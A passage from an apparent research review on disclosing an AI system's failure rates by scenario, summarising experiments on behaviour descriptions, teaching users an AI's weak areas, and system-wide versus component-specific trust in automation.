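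The FAA volunteers, though, also had experience that kept confirming the information on the card. The tool was unreliable in half of the scenarios where it gave advice, and after each scenario they saw how good its recommendations had been. It is less clear that a card would keep influencing someone who had consulted it 20 times without ever seeing the failure it described.

The dissertation also advises giving drivers as much information about potential problems as possible, because even exaggerated warnings lowered trust only at first. This advice seems to go too far. Drivers in the experiment used the cruise control regardless of what they had read, but a buyer with low initial trust might never switch it on. The drivers who read about false problems also soon stopped watching for them. To a driver, a false warning looks the same as a true one about a failure that happens once in 200 encounters,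 so people who learn to ignore false warnings may also ignore true ones about rare failures.

Developers could make a reminder more convincing by telling users about other people's experience. A driver who has safely encountered 20 stopped vehicles may dismiss a warning that the system "may not detect" one. They might take the warning more seriously if it said that the system had failed to detect a stopped vehicle for 95,000 other drivers, most of whom had never seen it fail before.

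## Showing people the AI's accuracy on each type of case

The experiments with controllers and drivers mostly described a system's weaknesses in words, but Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave participants accuracy figures. Some participants saw how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them, while others saw only its overall accuracy. Of all the experiments on this subject, this is the closest to a direct test of reporting failures by scenario.

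The researchers call this kind of information a behaviour description, a short statement of how an AI performs on one subgroup of cases. For example, a behaviour description for a spam filter could be "it wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time".

### Hotel reviews, satellite images and birds

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people on Mechanical Turk and paid them $2 each for about 15 minutes' work. Each person did one of three tasks: deciding whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, sorting satellite images into ten types of landscape, or sorting photographs of birds into ten species. For each task, the researchers randomly gave 25 people no AI, 25 an AI described as 90% accurate, and 25 the same AI with behaviour descriptions.

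The researchers simulated the AI, choosing its answers in advance so that everyone who used it saw the same number of mistakes. Each participant judged 30 cases, made up as follows.

| Cases | AI right | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary cases | 19 (95%) | Any | Any | Any |
| 5 weak cases | 2 (40%) | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
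| 5 weak cases | 1 (20%) | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

People in the third condition saw a description beside each of the ten weak cases. For a review, it might be "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". For an image, it showed how often the AI confused two particular classes. The 20 ordinary cases had no description.

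The AI was right on 22 of the 30 cases (73%) overall. The descriptions were very informative, because the AI was right on only 3 of the 10 cases with a description but 19 of the 20 without one. A participant who worked this out had good reason to follow the AI less on the cases with a description and more on the others.

### What the descriptions changed

The table shows where participants' accuracy differed between conditions by more than chance would easily explain. The size given for each difference is the midpoint of the range Cabrera and colleagues report.

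| Cases | AI alone, against no AI | AI with descriptions, against no AI | AI with descriptions, against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, all | No clear difference | About 14 points higher | No clear difference |
| Reviews, ordinary | About 14 points higher | About 21 points higher | No clear difference |
| Reviews, both weak groups | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
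| Satellite images, all | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Satellite images, ordinary | About 5 points higher | About 6 points higher | No clear difference |
| Satellite images, both weak groups | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Birds, all | No clear difference | About 8 points higher | No clear difference |
| Birds, ordinary | Higher | Higher | No clear difference |
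| Wrens | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Woodpeckers | Lower | No clear difference | Higher |

On reviews and birds, people who had the AI and the descriptions did better overall than people with no AI. But a developer deciding whether to publish failure rates already has an AI, so the last column matters most. When people already had the AI, the descriptions made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

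These results don't establish whether adding descriptions to the AI helped. On reviews, people with descriptions clearly beat people with no AI, while people with the AI alone did not, but the AI-alone group may have fallen only a little short of a clear result. With about 25 people in each condition, the margin of error on reviews was roughly 8 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a 5-point benefit from the descriptions.

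The woodpeckers are the exception. People with no AI could usually tell the two species apart. People with the AI alone did worse because they over-relied on it and accepted its wrong answers. The description corrected this, and people who also saw it did about as well as those with no AI. With six weak groups in the experiment, one might have shown a difference by luck, but that is unlikely here because the differences on woodpeckers would arise by chance only about 2 times in 1,000.

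Cabrera and colleagues summarise their findings more strongly, writing that descriptions can improve accuracy both by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more when it is more accurate. The results for woodpeckers support the claim about noticing failures, but those for the other five weak groups do not.

The claim about reliance has less support. The researchers say that people who saw the descriptions relied on the AI more on ordinary cases than people who had the AI alone, and they call this the more consistent of the two effects. But they infer it from people's accuracy and don't report how often people followed the AI. The only clear differences in accuracy on ordinary cases are between people who had an AI and people who had none. On reviews, the two groups with an AI differed by about 7 points, which is within the margin of error. The claim could still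 be true, since it would be sensible to rely more on an AI after learning that most of its mistakes fall into two small groups. There was no sign that the descriptions discouraged people from following the AI's good advice.

In an exploratory analysis, the accuracy of people with descriptions rose over the 30 cases by about 0.6 points per case on reviews and 0.3 on birds, or roughly 18 and 9 points from the first case to the last. People may therefore need practice before descriptions help them much. On birds, however, people who had the AI but no descriptions improved at a similar rate.

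### Trust ratings that did not move

At the end, participants who had used the AI rated how much they trusted it, how helpful it was and how likely they were to use it again. Cabrera and colleagues had expected descriptions to raise all three ratings, but found no significant difference in any task. Even in the bird task, where the description changed how people handled the woodpeckers, it did not significantly change their trust in the AI as a whole.

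This might mean that people distrusted the AI only on the types of cases it handled poorly, as Lee and See would hope, but a single overall rating cannot show whether they did.

A larger experiment suggests that such ratings are less sensitive. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI that judged whether marks on the skin might be melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The researchers varied what people learned beforehand, and one group read that small changes to a photograph, such as blurring or rotation, could greatly change the AI's answer. This warning described a general limitation rather than a failure rate for one type of mark.

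Participants then rated the AI's answer on each of 15 cases and filled in a 30-question trust scale. Those who had read about the limitation rated individual cases somewhat differently from those who had received the least information. On the overall scale, the two groups did not differ once the researchers allowed for other factors, such as how readily people trusted AI in general. An experiment that uses only one overall rating might therefore miss a disclosure's effect on people's opinions of particular answers.

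Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than anything they had read beforehand, but the evidence for this depends on the measure. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely people's case ratings matched the AI's accuracy, while the introduction they read explained about 3%. But the AI's accuracy differed between sets, so the match would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings. The two influences had about equal effects on the ratings themselves, with the set of cases explaining 6% of the variation and the introduction 5%.

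### When knowing about a weakness does not help

A person who learns that the AI is weak on some type of case still has to find the right answer. Suppose the AI is right on a share *a* of such cases, and the person alone would be right on a share *h*. Someone who stops following the AI and decides for themselves changes their accuracy by:

*h* − *a*

A warning therefore helps people only if they can do better than the AI and would otherwise have followed it. On satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help. They could see that a glacier was not a cloud, whatever the AI called it, so they had little use for a warning. On woodpeckers, people could also see the difference but tended to defer to the AI, and a warning could correct that.

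Reviews were harder. People with no AI got only 56% of them right, when guessing would have got 50%. Cabrera and colleagues think that people learned from the descriptions that the AI was probably wrong, but not what to do about it. Since a review is either genuine or fake, anyone who always gave the opposite of the AI's answer would have scored 60% on short reviews and 80% on those full of exclamation marks. Nothing in the results suggests that people did this. Perhaps they didn't think of it, or perhaps it seemed absurd to take an AI's answer as evidence that the opposite was true.

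Patients are often in the same position as the people judging reviews. The imaginary health assistant gives the right advice in 50 of 100 emergencies. Suppose that patients deciding for themselves would get 40 right. If they all read the failure rate and trusted their own judgement instead, 10 more would make the wrong decision. If they rang the nurse, who is right nine times in ten, 40 more would make the right decision than if they had followed the assistant. The warning could therefore do harm or good, depending on whether it tells patients whom to ring.

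### Three rules for writing descriptions

Cabrera and colleagues drew three rules for behaviour descriptions from earlier research.

- A description should be actionable. It should help people decide whether to override the AI and, if so, what to put in place of its answer.
- It should be simple, because people find it harder to spot an AI's errors when they have too much information about it.
- It should be significant, meaning that it concerns behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. People who see warnings all the time start to ignore them.

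The researchers used these rules to write their descriptions but did not test the rules, because everyone in the third condition saw descriptions written the same way. They say the descriptions for reviews broke the rule about being actionable.

The rules can also conflict. The description "This chatbot is unreliable in emergencies" is simple and significant, but it isn't specific enough for a patient to act on, because ChatGPT Health handled strokes well and asthma attacks badly. Separate descriptions for every condition would be more useful but harder to remember.

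Cabrera and colleagues argue that fixing an AI's failures is often slow or impossible, because collecting new training data is expensive and fixing one problem can cause another. Descriptions can protect people in the meantime. They could also warn existing users when an update makes the AI worse at something it used to do well.

### How the experiment differs from real use

A third of the cases in this experiment were weak ones, so participants had little time to forget the descriptions. The researchers chose this mix to keep the task short, but it made the AI's true accuracy 73% instead of the 90% they had told participants. They would have needed 120 ordinary cases instead of 20 to make the 90% true with the same ten weak cases. Participants would then have met a weak case about once in every 13, which is still far more often than most people ask a chatbot about an emergency.

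Both groups with an AI read the same false accuracy figure, so the comparison between them is fair. But Yin and colleagues found that people follow an AI more when they read that it is 90% accurate than when they read that it is 70% accurate. A truthful figure alone might have reduced over-reliance on the AI for the woodpeckers, leaving less over-reliance for the description to reduce.

The stakes were also low. Participants received $2 however well they did, and the researchers note that people may act more cautiously when mistakes have serious consequences. The participants were not experts in any of the tasks. An expert such as a radiologist might notice an AI's failures without being told.

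Finally, the interface marked the cases where the AI was weak, whereas a patient would have to recognise an emergency without help. Developers could mark some scenarios in the same way. For example, software can count the words in a review, or show a warning whenever the AI names either of two woodpeckers it tends to confuse. This is much harder for a chatbot that misses emergencies, because the software would have to detect the emergencies itself. If it could do that reliably, it could send those patients to hospital instead of showing them a warning.

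### Teaching people an AI's weak areas in advance

If the interface cannot mark the cases where the AI is weak, people have to learn to recognise them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach this with nine examples. Their participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI. The passages covered 11 topics, such as football or music, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

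To choose the examples, the researchers assumed that people treat a new question like the most similar example they have studied, if it is similar enough. A program tried every possible example with every range of questions to which a learner might apply it, kept the combination that would prevent the most mistakes, and then searched for the next. The researchers proved that, if learners never apply a lesson too broadly, this method achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best possible set of examples would.

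For each example, participants answered a question and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They next looked at two contrasting questions and some typical words from the topic, and wrote down a rule. They then answered 15 test questions with their rules on the screen. The AI was right on seven of these and wrong on eight. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one.

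| | Taught | Not taught | Taught, right lessons | Taught, wrong lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on all questions | 58.2 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Score on questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Score on questions they gave to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Share of questions they gave to the AI | 55.2% | 48.9% | 53.3% | 58.9% |

Teaching made no overall difference. The 50 people who had the lessons did better on the questions they answered themselves, but they gave the AI more questions that it got wrong. The comparison is not quite fair to the taught group, because the 50 untaught people could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. They may have used it mostly when they already agreed with it.

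Only 25 of the 50 participants who were taught drew the right lessons. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good only at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. Those who drew the right lessons scored 9 points higher than the others, but they may have been more careful readers who would have done better anyway.

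People did not always follow a rule even when it was correct. Someone who gave the AI questions at random would have scored about 47 on those questions, since the AI was right on 7 of the 15. People with the right lessons scored 53, but would have scored close to 100 on the topics they had studied if they had followed those lessons exactly. The AI in this experiment was perfectly consistent within each topic and the rules were on the screen, but people still gave it many questions they had reason to keep for themselves.

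### Finding and describing the weak areas automatically

Half of these participants had failed to describe the AI's weak areas correctly, so *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write the descriptions instead. Its method, IntegrAI, has four steps.

1. The researchers record how well people do on a set of cases alone, and when they choose to use the AI.
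2. A model converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers.
3. A program searches for groups of similar cases, or regions, where people would make fewer mistakes if they changed their habits. The lesson may be to use the AI more or to use it less.
4. A language model describes each region after reading 15 cases from inside it and 5 from outside. The program then finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model tries again.

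The language model first described one region of road photographs as highways at night. After two rounds of counterexamples, its description also included that the highway was uncongested, which distinguished the region from busy city streets.

The search in step 3 measures the value of teaching a region as:

gain = total loss under people's present habits − total loss if they followed the rule

The regions with the largest gain are therefore not always those where the AI does worst. If people already ignore the AI's mistakes, as they did with satellite images, teaching them about those mistakes gains nothing. "Loss" can mean any measure of harm, but if it only counts mistakes, a region with a few fatal errors will look less worth teaching than one with many trivial errors.

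Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. People looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with the help of an image-recognition model, or answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, with the help of GPT-3.5-turbo. Each lesson began with a practice case. The participant then saw the right answer, the description of the region, how accurate people and the AI were there, and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. In some conditions, participants also saw the recommendation during the test whenever a case fell into a known region.

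| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, which is unlikely to be chance even after correcting for the number of comparisons. They also cut the time people took per photograph from about 8 seconds to 6. People who had the lessons used the AI's answer on 25.5% of photographs, compared with 16.5% for those who had none, so the improvement may not have come from trusting the AI less. These averages combine regions where the lesson was to ignore the AI with regions where it was to use it.

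On MMLU, the lessons had no effect, and showing recommendations alone may have done harm. Accuracy fell by about 5 points and each question took 6 seconds longer. The drop in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.101 after correction for multiple comparisons), but there is a plausible reason for it. People scored only 53% on these questions by themselves, so when they followed advice to ignore the AI, they often had no better answer. Mozannar and colleagues attribute the lessons' lack of effect to the same gap in ability. They add that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included expressions of doubt, which warned people even without the lessons.

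Everyone in these experiments, including people who had no lessons, first saw a card that gave the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on several categories. The experiments therefore tested whether lessons add anything to a written breakdown, not whether a breakdown is better than an average. For traffic lights, the card gave the accuracy figures in this table:

| Type of photograph | AI right | Could people recognise it before finding any traffic lights? |
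|---|---|---|
| Six or more traffic lights | 90% | No |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% | No |
| Without traffic lights | 86% | No |
| Without cars | 83% | Yes |
| Taken in daylight or under an overcast sky | 75% | Yes |
| Hardly any pedestrians | 76% | Yes |

The card resembles what a developer might publish, and it shows that an accurate breakdown can be nearly useless. The AI was seriously weak only on photographs containing a few traffic lights, but the task was to find out whether there were any, so people could use the accuracy for those photographs only if they already knew the answer. The categories they could recognise, such as photographs without cars, had accuracies close to the average of 78%. The lessons may have helped partly because IntegrAI described its regions by things people could see, such as the type of road and the time of day.

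### Why the lessons failed on MMLU

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had not worked for a language model. One possibility was that GPT-3.5's mistakes were scattered too widely to teach. To check, the researchers defined two measures for any group of questions:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the model's wrong answers

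error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group has high coverage if it accounts for many of the model's mistakes, and a high error ratio if the model often fails on it. The researchers counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model failed on at least one in three cases. For GPT-3.5, all five of the mathematics subjects in MMLU qualified, as did two of the health subjects.

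Neither measure accounts for how much harm a failure does. In the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, among vignettes with a single correct answer, emergencies made up 20% of the chatbot's mistakes and had an error ratio of about 1.1. Cases where the patient could have stayed at home made up 51% of the mistakes, with an error ratio of about 1.8. By both measures, it would be more useful to warn people about needless appointments than about missed emergencies, though a missed emergency can do more harm. Stringham and colleagues do say that the threshold should depend on the setting, and that a lower one may suit medicine.

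It may be harder to teach people when to expect mistakes from more accurate models. On a set of school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five skills above the threshold, which together accounted for 38% of its mistakes. GPT-4o, itself now an old model, had only one, which accounted for 11%. People would have less to learn about GPT-4o, but what they learned would prepare them for a smaller share of its mistakes.

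The researchers next tested whether automatic methods could rediscover known weaknesses. Another language model scored each generated description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). IntegrAI never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions at that level often left out something important. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages of up to about 4.5. People in the earlier experiment may have learned little about GPT-3.5 because its weak areas were poorly described.

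Stringham and colleagues also thought the earlier experiment had measured the wrong thing, because a person can correctly decide not to trust the AI and still get the question wrong. So they asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, only whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied the descriptions from the earlier experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (*d* = 0.88).

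This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the study had no untaught comparison group and people may do better the second time they see a question. The researchers had first tried to recruit ordinary online workers, but even after they rewrote the instructions, only two of the six in a trial run seemed to understand the task.

The benefit also depended heavily on the subject. These are the largest gains and losses in how accurately people predicted the AI's failures:

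| Subject | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions mentioned nearly all the subjects on which people improved. On the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that did not quite fit. A published list of weaknesses could mislead people in the same way. For example, someone who reads that a chatbot does badly on asthma attacks might assume that it is safe for other breathing problems.

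Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help people who know they should not use an AI but cannot do the task themselves. In a quiz, such people can only guess, but someone whose inhaler has stopped working can call an ambulance without knowing what is wrong with them.

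## When one reported weakness lowers trust in everything

A person who learns that a chatbot misses half of emergencies may stop trusting it with colds as well. Cabrera and colleagues saw no sign of this when they showed people an AI's accuracy on its weak cases. But psychologists have often found that when people work with several automated aids at once, one bad aid lowers their trust in the good ones.

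Psychologists distinguish component-specific trust, in which people judge each part of a system on its own record, from system-wide trust, in which they treat the parts as a single unit. A fault in one part lowers trust in the others only when trust is system-wide. Reporting failures by scenario therefore works best if people's trust is component-specific or close to it.

### One bad aid among two, four or eight

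Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to watch two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had an automated aid that checked it for faults, and people could accept or ignore what the aid told them. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). People appeared to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability, rather than judge each aid separately.

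With only two gauges, a bad aid is half of the system, so it is not very surprising that people generalised from it. Later experiments made the bad aid a smaller part of the system. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, with one aid that was 70% reliable and seven that were always right. The bad aid still made people less willing to depend on the other seven, especially when it raised false alarms rather than missed real faults. Overlooking an emergency is a miss, so a chatbot that does this might damage trust elsewhere less than one that raises false alarms.

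System-wide trust can make people too cautious, but it can also lead them to trust the weak part too much. The table shows what people would believe if they averaged everything together. The last two rows use the imaginary health assistant, which is right on 98.5% of routine questions and 50% of emergencies.

| System | Weak part | Other parts | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gauges | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
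| Four gauges | 70% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Eight gauges | 70% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Health assistant, weighted by number of requests | 50% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Health assistant, both scenarios weighted equally | 50% | 98.5% | 74.3% |

With eight gauges, people who trusted every aid at the same average level would trust the seven good aids about 4 points too little and the bad one about 26 points too much. Users of the health assistant who averaged the two scenarios, weighted by how common each is, would get the overall average again and learn nothing about emergencies from the breakdown.

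Users might instead give both rows of a two-row table equal weight. They would then think the assistant was right only 74% of the time, which is worse than the nurse, who is right 90% of the time. They might take routine questions to the nurse as well, although the assistant answers those better. A developer could make this mistake less likely by publishing how common each scenario is alongside its failure rate.

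People probably blend the scenarios together only partly. Someone whose estimate for each scenario lay halfway between its true accuracy and the overall average would expect the assistant to be right on about 98% of routine questions and 74% of emergencies. The emergency estimate is still far too high, but it is low enough to make ringing the nurse look better.

### Telling people how reliable each aid is

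The participants in these experiments may have judged the aids as a group because they had not worked out which one was unreliable. If so, telling them should help. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, using four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. They gave people information and feedback about the aids, much as a failure report would.

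People performed better overall with the information and feedback. But their agreement rates (how often they accepted each aid's recommendation) showed that they still largely treated the aids as a single unit.

It may seem odd that people could do better without distinguishing between the aids, but they could have done so simply by following all of them more. Suppose three aids are always right and the fourth is right 70% of the time. Each recommendation is a yes or a no, and people cannot tell which ones are wrong. If they accept a share *g* of the recommendations from an aid with reliability *r*, their accuracy on that gauge is:

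*rg* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)

These hypothetical figures show what happens if information raises *g* from 80% to 90% for every aid.

| | Before information | After information |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with every aid | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the three good gauges | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the bad gauge | 62% | 66% |
| Overall accuracy | 75.5% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rises by 8.5 points, even though people trust the bad aid exactly as much as the good ones. Geels and colleagues' result may have come about differently, but if a study of failure reports measured only overall performance, researchers could mistake a general increase in reliance for better judgement about where to rely on the system. Relying more on a chatbot in emergencies could be dangerous.

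Other experiments also found that giving people information about each component does not fully stop an unreliable one from lowering trust in the rest. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, by Winter, Rice and Reid, describes an earlier four-gauge experiment in which people still showed system-wide trust despite receiving accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had people supervise four simulated drones. According to *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, by Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), feedback on each component stopped people from trusting all of them equally, but an unreliable one still reduced trust in the reliable ones.

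The FAA volunteers who had a card explaining their route-planning tool seem to have done better, but they dealt with one condition at a time, while people watching gauges had to keep track of several aids at once. The FAA results were also self-reports, whereas Geels and colleagues looked at what people did, and people may know that two aids differ but still treat them the same.

### A false alarm on an aeroplane

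Other researchers have asked people to imagine a failure. Rice and colleagues had 94 Americans imagine a four-hour flight. For some of them, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that there was no emergency. Everyone then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust). In a second survey, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and for some of them the low-fuel light came on when the tank was nearly full. Everyone rated their trust in the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the brakes.

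Rice and colleagues conclude that distrust spread from the device that failed, the masks, to the other four. Their main comparison is weak support for this, because it averages trust over all five devices, including the masks. A large enough fall in trust in the masks could lower the average by itself.

Mehta and Rice removed this problem in *System Wide Trust*. They gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 people in the United States and India and repeated the analysis without the masks. People who had read about the failure still had clearly lower trust in the other devices and the airline's staff, taken together. The staff included the pilot, the flight attendants and the airline's chief executive.

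The table compares these surveys with Winter and colleagues' survey of 98 Europeans, which used the same story. The effects are in partial eta squared, a version of η² that leaves out variation due to the other factors in the analysis.

| Survey | Effect of the failure on trust | How much the effect differed between the things rated |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, flight | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Rice and colleagues, rental car | 0.33 | 0.30 |
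| Winter and colleagues, flight | 0.09 | 0.02 (uncertain) |
| Mehta and Rice, flight, masks left out | 0.18 | 0.03 (devices against staff) |

In both surveys by Rice and colleagues, the loss of trust varied greatly between devices, most likely because the failed device lost much more trust than the rest. If so, people's trust was partly specific to each device. The Europeans distinguished less between devices, and Winter and colleagues report that trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

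In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*, Winter, Rice and colleagues (2016) repeated the aeroplane and car surveys with 782 people in the United States and India and found the effect again. The effect therefore seems reliable in what people say, but none of these surveys measured what they would do.

Some of this spread may be sensible, because the same airline maintains all the devices, which the researchers treat as unrelated. Suppose one plane in ten is badly maintained, and masks drop by mistake on one in 100 flights on those planes and one in 1,000 flights on the rest. A passenger who sees the masks drop should raise their estimate of the chance that the plane is badly maintained from 10% to about 53%, and would then have good reason to worry about the landing gear.

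Readers of a breakdown of an AI's failures have more information than these passengers, who knew nothing about the other devices and had to guess. If a developer has tested its chatbot on thousands of routine questions and reports that it fails on 1.5% of them, its failure rate in emergencies should not change anyone's view of how it handles routine questions. Readers who do not trust the developer's tests have more reason to generalise from emergencies to routine questions.

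Emotion may account for part of the effect. In both surveys by Rice and colleagues, people who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the devices that had not failed, and these feelings explained about a fifth of the variation in that loss. Among Mehta and Rice's Indian participants, the link between the failure and trust in the other devices was about half as strong once the researchers controlled for how people felt about the situation. If feelings matter this much, distrust might spread least from a table of failure rates, more from oxygen masks falling from the ceiling, and most from a news story about a patient who died.

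### One voice or four

Designers have tried to keep people's trust in different parts of a system separate by making the parts look different. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which drones differed in colour, size and wing shape, but distrust of one still spread to the others.

Lopez and colleagues tried giving each part of a system its own voice. They had 82 students use a simulated smart home to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. Over the next 48, it failed 40% of the time in the living room and never elsewhere. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

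| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust, other rooms (average) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use, living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use, other rooms (average) | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

Students who heard four voices lost trust only in the living room. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encouraged component-specific trust. They interpret the results for students who heard one voice as system-wide trust, because those students' trust in the other rooms changed even though those rooms worked as well as before.

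But with one voice, trust in the other rooms rose, whereas with gauges distrust had spread. The rise made students' trust more accurate, since the automation in those rooms never made a mistake. By the end, students who heard one voice trusted the good rooms 44 points more than the bad one, compared with 18 points for students who heard four voices. A developer who wants people to distinguish between strong and weak areas might therefore prefer the single voice.

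Lopez and colleagues considered whether these students were simply learning how reliable the other rooms were, but thought system-wide trust was a more likely explanation. They also cited earlier evidence that a reliable system seems more trustworthy next to an unreliable one. If failure reports have a similar effect, reading about a chatbot's weakness in emergencies could make people trust it more with colds.

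The choice of voices had no detectable effect on how students changed their use of the automation when its reliability changed. Both groups used it less in the living room than elsewhere once it began to fail there. The task was easy and had no time limit, and students were very confident they could do it by hand. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people may need conditions like these to treat each part separately, because many experiments that found system-wide trust kept people busy with hard or simultaneous tasks.

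### Experience with the system

People who know a system well may be better at confining their distrust to the part that failed. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots supervised four drones from a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the six scenarios, one drone made a fairly mild error. It lagged behind its formation and then corrected itself, according to Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. The pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly. But with so few pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and Joseph Lyons, who led it, told Dolan that other researchers needed to repeat it.

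Practice with a system may also affect whether people trust its parts separately. Lopez and colleagues point out that three of the few studies to find component-specific trust ran over several days. In two of them, by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, and their trust in one could change without affecting their trust in the others.

New experiments still find system-wide trust among novices. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had people monitor two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, people trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health are closer to novices than to fighter pilots. They may use it every day, but they get almost no practice using it in emergencies.

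### From separate devices to a single AI

All of these experiments used separate devices, or at least separate rooms. A chatbot answers questions about colds and chest pain in the same window and under the same name, so applying the results to scenarios within one AI is an inference. People could find it harder to trust an AI differently in each scenario when they cannot see separate parts. The study by Biswas and colleagues is some evidence for this, since people carried their opinion of what seemed to be one assistant from one task to the next. However, students in the smart home with a single voice still distinguished sharply between rooms.

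Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) studied trust in a swarm of robots that coordinate with their neighbours, which is closer to a single system, in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*. The more robots were degraded, the less willing people were to rely on the swarm, even after controlling for how well it found its targets. Reporting failures by scenario also draws attention to weak parts without changing how well the whole system performs, so it could lower overall trust in the same way.

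One possible reason distrust did not visibly spread in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment is that the screen marked the weak cases, so people did not have to remember them. People watching gauges had to keep track of how reliable each aid was on their own. Readers of a published report would usually have to do the same.

Cabrera and colleagues' participants also read about the AI's weaknesses before accepting its answers, while the imaginary passengers learned about the masks when they fell. The cruise control experiments suggest that this timing matters, since drivers who knew the system's limits in advance did not lose trust when it reached them. But information did not prevent system-wide trust in Geels and colleagues' study, which is a reason for doubt.

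Alternatively, distrust may have spread, but the experiment was too small to detect it. A fall in reliance on good advice could be too slight to show up in people's accuracy, especially on tasks they could do well without help.

### The effect of listing failures

A list of failures could also make an AI seem less reliable overall because of the unpacking effect, which is unrelated to system-wide trust. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described this effect, in which people tend to think an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

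Tversky and Koehler explained this by supposing that people judge a description of an event by how much evidence for it comes to mind, which they called its support, *s*. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is then:

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

If *A* consists of two separate possibilities, *A*₁ and *A*₂, its support is usually less than the support for the two when listed:

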